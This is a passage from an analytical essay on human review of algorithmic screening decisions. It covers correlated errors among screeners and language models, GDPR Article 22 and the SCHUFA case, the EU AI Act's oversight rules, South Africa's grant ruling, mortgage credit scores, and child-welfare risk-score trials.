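The gains above disappear if the screeners make the same mistakes. Suppose the second screener approves exactly the candidates the first one approved. Two screeners in series then pass 240 good and 210 bad candidates, the same as one screener. The "either of two" rule also gives this result, as does the committee if its third member agrees every time. The agency pays for extra reviews that don't change who is approved.

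A second screener who sometimes copies the first adds less value. If the second screener judges half the files independently and approves the rest automatically, 216 good and about 137 bad candidates pass. The net value is about 80, halfway between 30 for one screener and 129 for two independent ones. At a cost of 0.05 per review, the second screener isn't worth the money if they copy more than about 77% of the time.

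A reviewer can repeat an algorithm's mistake without deferring to it. If both rely on a database that wrongly lists an applicant as employed, a reviewer who reads the record carefully will still reach the same wrong answer. Sah also warns that communication can spread errors between people, which is a reason to let reviewers form a view before they see the score. How often reviewers catch an algorithm's errors, and how often different scorers err on the same cases, are empirical questions.

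### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want an approval step even if it never improved a decision, partly because it makes someone responsible. A family that loses a flat can complain to an official or vote out a mayor, but it cannot hold a formula to account in these ways. An official who must approve the result cannot easily blame the software.

This argument works only if the official has the time, information and authority to disagree. Otherwise the official takes the blame for the output of somebody else's algorithm. Responsibility also does not always require approving each case. A named official could approve the scoring system as a whole, publish its results and answer for them. South Africa's Constitutional Court took a similar view of social policy in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009), saying that a government must disclose its research, the alternatives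 it considered and its reasons for choosing a policy.

People can also claim that an authority owes them reasons when it refuses them something they need. A points grid can provide these fairly well, by showing an applicant that she had 62 points, that the cut-off was 70 and which criteria she did not meet. A human reviewer's explanation may be less accurate, especially if the reviewer approved the algorithm's choice first and thought of the reasons afterwards. But if the applicant replies that the sister listed on her form has moved out of their flat, the grid cannot take that into account. On this view, the authority owes her somebody who can hear the reply and act on it. Either an appeal or an approval step can provide this.

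The last reason for a separate approval step is that someone must be able to stop a faulty system, as NHS Blood and Transplant did when it removed the untested change from its liver software in 2019. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time may find each refusal plausible and miss the pattern. Doctors found the liver score's problem with cancer patients by monitoring offers across the whole scheme. An agency that wants this protection needs people who monitor results across all cases and have the authority to suspend the system, as well as a procedure to use while it is suspended.

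An agency has to weigh these reasons against accuracy when the two conflict. In the example with the improved algorithm, the reviewer reduced the value the agency gained by about 30 units for every 1,000 applicants. Someone who thinks responsibility is worth that loss can still favour approval. But an agency might get most of these benefits from audits, appeals and a power to suspend the algorithm, without letting a reviewer overturn so many good choices.

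### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

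Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an agency cannot escape the ban on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an official sign every result. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A harder case arises when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information, and the court had to decide whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision by producing the score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made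 a decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that treating the score as mere preparation would make it possible to circumvent Article 22. The Court was also concerned that people could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision if the score did not count as one, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

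The ruling means that a formal second decision may not be enough if the second decision-maker relies too heavily on the first. Verfassungsblog points out that the Court inferred this reliance from the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Such a finding is good evidence of reliance but not proof, because independent judgment can produce the same record, as with the two housing reviewers.

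The usual arrangement, in which an algorithm screens applications before a person reviews them, can conflict with Article 22. In the grant example, staff review the 450 applications that pass the algorithm but not the 550 it rejects. If a refusal affects applicants seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, the agency has made 550 automated decisions, however carefully staff review the rest. To avoid this, a person would have to consider the rejected applications too, which would remove much of the saving.

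AK Europa reports that the European Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier, as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Member states were less keen. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, left out the changes to the structure of Article 22. That draft came early in the negotiations and did not settle the final wording.

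### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both how developers build AI systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets into a school or university, or who is eligible for essential public benefits. A points grid may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The French housing grids may therefore be exempt from a duty that would apply to a statistical model doing the same job.

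Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and to stop the system. A separate provision requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act does not generally require anybody to approve each result, so an agency could comply by having overseers step in only when something looks wrong. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this second check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

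The two-person check is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, and their theory helps explain it. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 20 are correct matches, and each verifier confirms 90% of correct matches and 20% of false ones. One verifier would confirm 18 correct matches and 16 false ones. If two must agree and their errors are independent, about 16 correct matches and 3 false ones remain. Requiring two is better if detaining the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. Verifying separately guards against copying, but it cannot make the errors fully independent, because two people who look at the same blurred picture may both mistake a stranger for the suspect.

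None of these duties applied yet in late 2026. The main deadline had been August 2026, but lawmakers separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus so that they could extend the deadline before it passed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records a provisional agreement on 7 May and a vote in the European Parliament on 16 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the main rules for a European agency that uses AI to allocate benefits are Article 22 and national law.

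### The South African grant ruling

South African judges have examined what happens when automated checks have almost no human correction. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency pandemic support. It pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults with little or no income. The social security agency, SASSA, checked each application against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and asked banks how much money the applicant's account had received. It refused applicants who had received more than 624 rand in a month.

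The rules do not rank applicants or set a fixed number of grants, but the budget allowed for only about 10.5 million people, while the government estimated that 18.3 million were eligible. The campaign groups Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants argued that the checks kept spending down by excluding people who had a right to the money.

Judge Leonard Twala largely agreed in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, so people could still appear as employed or as students when they no longer were. The bank check was more current, but it counted every deposit as income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money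 the applicant received for somebody else.

The National Treasury replied that no other method could prove income as reliably on such a scale, and that applicants could appeal against mistakes. Twala accepted that a large public programme needs protection against fraud and wrongful payments. But he held that it must be fair, and that the government was using these checks to reduce the number of recipients. He declared both the database checks and the bank test unconstitutional.

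The appeal was a second step, but it repeated the errors of the first because applicants could not submit new evidence. A woman whose account had received her neighbour's money, for example, could not prove whose it was. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the two organisations cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. The high rejection rate is more likely due to the limits of the appeal than to the accuracy of the first decisions, because reviewers had no way to learn what the databases had missed. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with further evidence.

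Twala ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, where staff can help, and struck down the ban on new evidence in appeals, but he did not require an official to approve each grant. Meaningful human involvement in this ruling therefore depends less on an official's approval than on whether a person can consider facts that the automated check leaves out. Twala was also wary of unlimited human discretion, and criticised the rules for leaving officials to resolve conflicts between the two checks without proper guidance, although his final order did not address this. Gaffley concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments must monitor them.

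The ruling is not final. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. That figure covers more than correcting mistaken refusals, since Twala also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. The appeal judges asked whether it was fair to make people apply online if they could not afford a phone.

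Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The government has also delayed a permanent replacement until the court rules, because a ruling against the current rules could force it to redesign the new ones.

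## Do competing scoring systems make different mistakes?

Several scoring systems, or a separate approval step, help less when the scorers misjudge the same candidates. How much less depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 when one scorer's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 when the errors always rise and fall together.

Suppose each of n scorers has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. To find the variance of their average, add n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ², then divide by n². The result is

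error variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding scorers shrinks only the second part. The table shows how much of a single scorer's error variance remains.

| Scorers averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

When scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, averaging their scores removes at most 40% of the error variance, however many scorers are added. In the earlier bell-curve example, selecting the top tenth on one score gave an average benefit of 1.24, against 1.75 with perfect information. Adding more scorers with ρ = 0.6 would raise that benefit to no more than 1.39, whereas it would approach 1.75 if their errors were independent.

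The formula also implies that n scorers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 when ρ = 0.6.

### Measurements on language models

Researchers were measuring shared failures before language models were commonly used for scoring. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far separate systems exclude the same people, particularly when the systems are built from shared components. In 2023 Toups and colleagues studied systems already in use and again found similar outcomes across them.

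*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. The study counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

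They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones for 450 of the pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from using human ratings as the standard, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model seems too generous on it. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, even models with independent errors would show a correlation of 0.5.

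Three studies report correlations for other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) covers 15 small models' rough estimates of unknown quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last two columns show the formula applied to each result.

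| Task | Scorers | Average ρ | Worth in independent scorers | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| Estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Rating résumés | 20 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 1.53 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.30 |

In Kohli's test, a majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If each model had been just as accurate but their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

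People seem to differ more in their mistakes. The human annotators in Kohli's data were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on the first set of items. However, Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, which makes it hard for many people to be wrong on the same item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation among human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research on other questions.

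Models also differ more on some tasks than others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several traits. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.85 for sentiment (how positive a text is), but only 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for a measure of specificity. A housing office that asks models to score something as vague as "vulnerability" might therefore get quite different lists. Those differences would not make the average score accurate, since the models may be measuring different things. The study's correlations measure only agreement between scores, with no correct answer to check them against.

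### What shared errors do to applicants

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In one test, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, compared with 75% when all firms used the same model. Using different models therefore got many more people an interview, though far fewer than independent judgments would have. The test did not consider who was qualified, so some of the excluded 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

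In a second test, each firm had one job and each applicant could take only one. Among the markets that used language models, firms made their worst hires when they all shared one randomly chosen model, as the theory of monoculture predicts. They made their best hires when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

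A simple calculation shows why accuracy can matter so much. Suppose two scorers each wrongly approve a share p of unqualified candidates. The share that both approve is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 20% and ρ is 0.36, both scorers approve 9.8% of unqualified candidates. Replacing one scorer with a less similar one, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but reducing each scorer's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

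In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from the internal activity of 15 models, drawn from five families, whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An agency that buys its second algorithm from another company may therefore gain very little.

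Choosing models by measuring how they differ can reduce shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by testing how well pairs of answers compress together, since answers with similar wording and structure compress into a smaller file. Groups of five models chosen for their differences on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. This gain is useful and takes little effort, but most of the wrong answers remained.

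### When everyone fails at once

The average pairwise correlation between algorithms' errors can hide the failures that matter most to candidates, which are those every algorithm shares. Suppose three algorithms each misjudge half of the candidates. If they err independently, all three misjudge one candidate in eight. Now suppose the candidates fall into four equal groups. All three algorithms misjudge the first group, and each of the other groups is misjudged by a different single algorithm. Every algorithm still errs on half of the candidates, and any two both err on a quarter, as independent ones would, so the correlation between each pair is still zero. But all three misjudge a quarter of the candidates instead of an eighth.

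*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of June 2026, all failed the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between them predicted only 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison rests on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar excess on programming tasks. When every model gets a problem wrong, neither a vote nor any other rule for choosing among their answers can give the right one.

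An agency's algorithms can have a low average correlation and still all reject some of the same qualified applicants. To find out whether this happens, the agency should count the qualified applicants whom every algorithm rejects.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two algorithms can make mistakes on the same files without sharing a flaw, because some files are hard for anyone to judge. Suppose half of a housing office's files are easy and half are hard, and each algorithm errs on 10% of the easy files and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. An analyst who knows only the overall rate and assumes independent errors would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of files. But if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 1% of the easy files and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13%. The 4 percentage points of excess agreement disappear once the analyst accounts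 for difficulty.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used, for which the chance rate is calculated as if all wrong answers were equally likely. When they added a difficulty level for each item, the estimated excess correlation fell sharply, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

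This does not prove that the models were independent. Nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, so the analyst has to infer difficulty from how many models fail. If every algorithm in the housing office underrates families who have moved often, the analyst will classify those families' files as hard and attribute the errors to that difficulty instead of the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 models that predict people's incomes. Forty of them were random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. When they analysed the forests alone, the forests seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared when they added other kinds of model that succeeded where the forests failed.

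Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of scorers look independent. They advise analysts to decide beforehand what agreement they would consider legitimate, to use a varied set of models, and to report results under several baselines. In one of their two leaderboard datasets, they grouped models with similar errors and found that the groups corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to the kinds of question the models were good at. Jo and colleagues concluded that those models did share some flaws.

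To avoid this circularity, Kohli measured difficulty without using the models, grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the first set of items. This is evidence that the models share flaws that difficulty doesn't explain, although items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for a language model.

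The choice of baseline makes no difference to a household that both algorithms wrongly reject. In the housing example, both analysts agree that the two algorithms misjudge the same 13% of files. But the remedy depends on why both algorithms fail. If the files are hard to judge because they lack information, the office should collect more, perhaps by interviewing the family. If the algorithms share a flaw, a different kind of scorer could correct it using the same file.

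### Training models to fail on different people

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a designer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. They call a method "monoculture-robust" if it achieves this. Whether this is possible depends on why the models fail.

Competing models sometimes make the same mistake because of their training data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that is well qualified but has an unusual record. A sample of 1,000 past cases will contain nobody from that group about 37% of the time. Every model trained on such a sample may reject the whole group, no matter how many the designer trains. With 5,000 cases, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases only more data can reliably prevent the shared failure.

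Other failures come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. Here the designer can train again on the same data with new random choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "replicable" methods, which usually give a person the same result when the random choices stay fixed and the data sample changes. The sample then matters little, so each new set of random choices is a nearly fresh chance for the applicant. If one training run misjudges a person with probability q, and two samples lead to different predictions with probability at most r, the chance that k runs all misjudge that person is at most

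(2q + √r)ᵏ,

for at least a share 1 − √r of possible samples. With q = 10%, r = 1% and three runs, the limit is 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples.

However, replicable methods need a lot of data. Training each of the three models on a separate full-sized sample would reduce the chance of a triple failure to 0.1³, or 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues consider this more efficient unless the designer wants replicability for other reasons. If the amount of data is fixed, they suggest splitting it. If some available rule classifies everybody correctly, two models trained on separate halves have a better worst-case guarantee against both failing than one model trained on all the data has against failing.

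However, each half-trained model may be less accurate. This trade-off suits a person who can apply to several lenders and needs only one to agree, but it suits an approval process badly because a candidate has to pass every model.

### Two credit scores for one mortgage

American mortgage lenders have long applied one formula to data from several sources. Many sell their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that require a "tri-merge" report, in which an approved algorithm scores the borrower's records from each of the three credit bureaus (Inman, 2025). For decades that algorithm was Classic FICO. Lenders normally use the middle of the three scores, so one bureau's mistaken record of an unpaid bill has limited effect. But if the formula itself underrates people with short credit histories, all three of their scores will be too low.

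A second formula could correct that kind of error. The 2018 Credit Score Competition Act required the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to create a process for approving other scores, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026). The FHFA announced in 2025 that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 alongside FICO, but the two companies began accepting it only in 2026. The first stage was limited to 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. In September the FHFA opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders who sell to the two companies, according to Once's *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (2026).

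VantageScore's share of mortgages packaged for investors rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to the company behind the score (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). The FHFA plans to fully introduce a newer FICO model, 10T, by September 2028 and to retire Classic FICO.

The lender chooses which of the two formulas to use, so they do not work as a joint check. Since September, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also used one table of upfront fees for both. Suppose the fee falls at 740 points, and a borrower has 735 on one score and 745 on the other. The lender can offer a cheaper loan by submitting the 745, and may lose the customer to a rival if it does not. Lenders may therefore shop for the more lenient score. The companies that make the scores face a similar temptation, since a more generous formula may win them more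 business.

The less correlated the errors of two scores are, the more useful a second score is, but also the more a lender can gain by picking the higher one. Suppose both scores are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of ρ. Picking the higher score raises the average borrower's score by 20 × √((1 − ρ)/π), which is about 11 points if the errors are independent and 7 if ρ is 0.6. Averaging the two scores would let their errors partly cancel and would leave lenders no choice between scores.

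Taking the higher score does less damage when places are limited, because the cut-off rises as more people clear it. Mortgage fees, by contrast, follow a table that changes only when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac revise it. The companies could raise the thresholds to compensate for lenders choosing the higher score, but borrowers whose lenders used only one score would then pay higher fees as well.

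The evidence so far shows that lenders have this incentive, but not how often they act on it. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) cites Fannie Mae data showing that 37% of applications through Fannie Mae's underwriting software in September included a VantageScore, compared with 5% of loans packaged that month. The gap could mean that lenders looked at both scores and often chose FICO, but it could equally reflect the delay between an application and the sale of the loan. A higher score also isn't always too lenient. VantageScore says its model uses more data, so it may correctly recognise reliable borrowers whom Classic FICO underrates.

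The Mortgage Bankers Association wants to let lenders use just one bureau's report, which would be cheaper, while others favour two. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* that Bank of America Securities found that using two bureaus instead of three raises borrowers' scores under either formula. A lender free to choose any one bureau and either formula could pick from six scores for each borrower.

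In July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released both new scores for loans from about 2013 to 2025, as Nunes (2026) reported in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*. Outside researchers can now test how much the formulas differ by comparing the scores with who later missed payments and counting the borrowers whom both formulas misjudged. The data cover only loans the two companies bought, so they cannot show how many people turned down under Classic FICO would have repaid.

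## Do human reviewers correct an algorithm's mistakes?

Overriding an algorithm at random usually does harm. Suppose an algorithm makes a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 1,000 files and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who reverses a tenth of its recommendations without any insight will fix 20 mistakes and create 80. To break even, the reviewer must be four times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the algorithm is wrong on a share e of files, and the reviewer reverses a share c of its wrong recommendations and a share f of its right ones, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

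c / f > (1 − e) / e.

The required ratio is 4 when the algorithm is wrong on 20% of files, 19 when it is wrong on 5% and 99 when it is wrong on 1%. Reviewers of a very accurate algorithm therefore have to be very selective about overriding it, unless the mistakes they correct are much worse than the ones they introduce.

To be that selective, a reviewer needs information that the algorithm lacks, such as what a teacher said on the phone, and must recognise when that information should outweigh the recommendation. Psychologists describe two ways to fail at this. Automation bias means following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person's own judgment.

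### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Much of the best field evidence comes from American child protection agencies, which decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Few families want an investigation, but agencies still have to allocate their investigators' time because they cannot visit everyone.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a screening tool in August 2016. It uses government records to score each report about a child from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home or reported again. A staff screener then decides whether to send an investigator. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, although the screener can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

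For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, often by returning zeros for events in a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

Screeners compensated well for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and in about 30% of the others. The investigators' decisions support these choices. Of the families they visited in the same score range, they accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

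Screeners were less likely to correct scores that were too high. They declined to send investigators to 43% of the reports marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all reports marked mandatory, which is a small difference. However, some of the mistaken marks may have been for families just below the threshold, who may still have needed a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they could open the underlying records, which showed the correct history, and because they had learned the job without a score. The screeners may not have known which scores were faulty, since relying mainly on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. But they did not ignore the tool. The county investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while its overall investigation rate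 stayed at about 45%.

The tool also corrected some of the screeners' errors. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that before the county introduced the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward, mainly among the high-risk reports that the tool tended to mark for investigation. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. These figures compare screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not, so they do not measure whether the overrides improved on the tool's recommendations.

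### Caseworkers who kept to their first decision

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discuss each report. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool that scored children from 1 to 20, and randomly chose which teams could use it. Teams with access read the family's history and the new report, formed a first view, and only then looked up the score.

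The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but made little use of those in between. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the chance of removal associated with each score, which the teams could have used to agree on a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

When a score agreed with their decision, the teams accepted it without question. When it disagreed, they usually looked for faults in the tool. Some of their objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a parent's recent relapse. Other objections rested on guesses, because caseworkers did not always know what the tool had already counted. They assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

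Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions overall, and only two reports on which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family. Both changes increased scrutiny, which is also the safer choice for a caseworker who might later be blamed for missing abuse.

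The study did not follow the children, so the transcripts show how caseworkers used the tool but not whether they were right to set it aside. The transcripts also date from the tool's first months in one county, which has since changed the tool and its meetings.

### A trial that followed the children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did measure what happened to the children. The randomised trial ran for 17 months in another Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for some families but not others. The score estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. As in Douglas County, it left out the new allegation.

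Grimon and Mills compared the children's later hospital records. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Hospital outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
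| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% for overall harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

None of the first four results is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, but a combined index of harm is (p = 0.046). The last result is the most striking, although Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison.

The agency achieved this because its teams became better at choosing which families to leave alone. It did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate later suffered less harm if the team had seen a score. This may be because teams with a score discussed different things. Their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and, for families with a longer history, what was new. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as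 those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long family history and left the teams more time to think about the current allegation.

A high score also does not mean that another visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. The proof in favour of following a single ranking holds only if scores rank people by expected benefit, but this score ranked children by risk. The teams may have accounted for part of the difference between risk and benefit.

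The law did not allow the agency to test the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated its results by assuming that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom staff had investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, though the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is therefore better evidence that the score helped the teams than that the teams outperformed the algorithm. A defender of optimisation could add that a fairer comparison would be with an algorithm that reads the new allegation and predicts the benefit of a visit.

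The estimates are clearer on fairness. Following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it, with no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm to these children.

Reviewers can also improve results by following a score more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial in Northampton County covering 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while changing little for the others. Reports of later maltreatment fell. Because outcomes in Colorado improved without closer agreement between reviewers and the algorithm, how often the two agree is a poor guide to whether review works.

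### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Overrides look much worse in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which covers 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service work. The firms introduced an online test rating applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a major problem, with the median worker staying only 99 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

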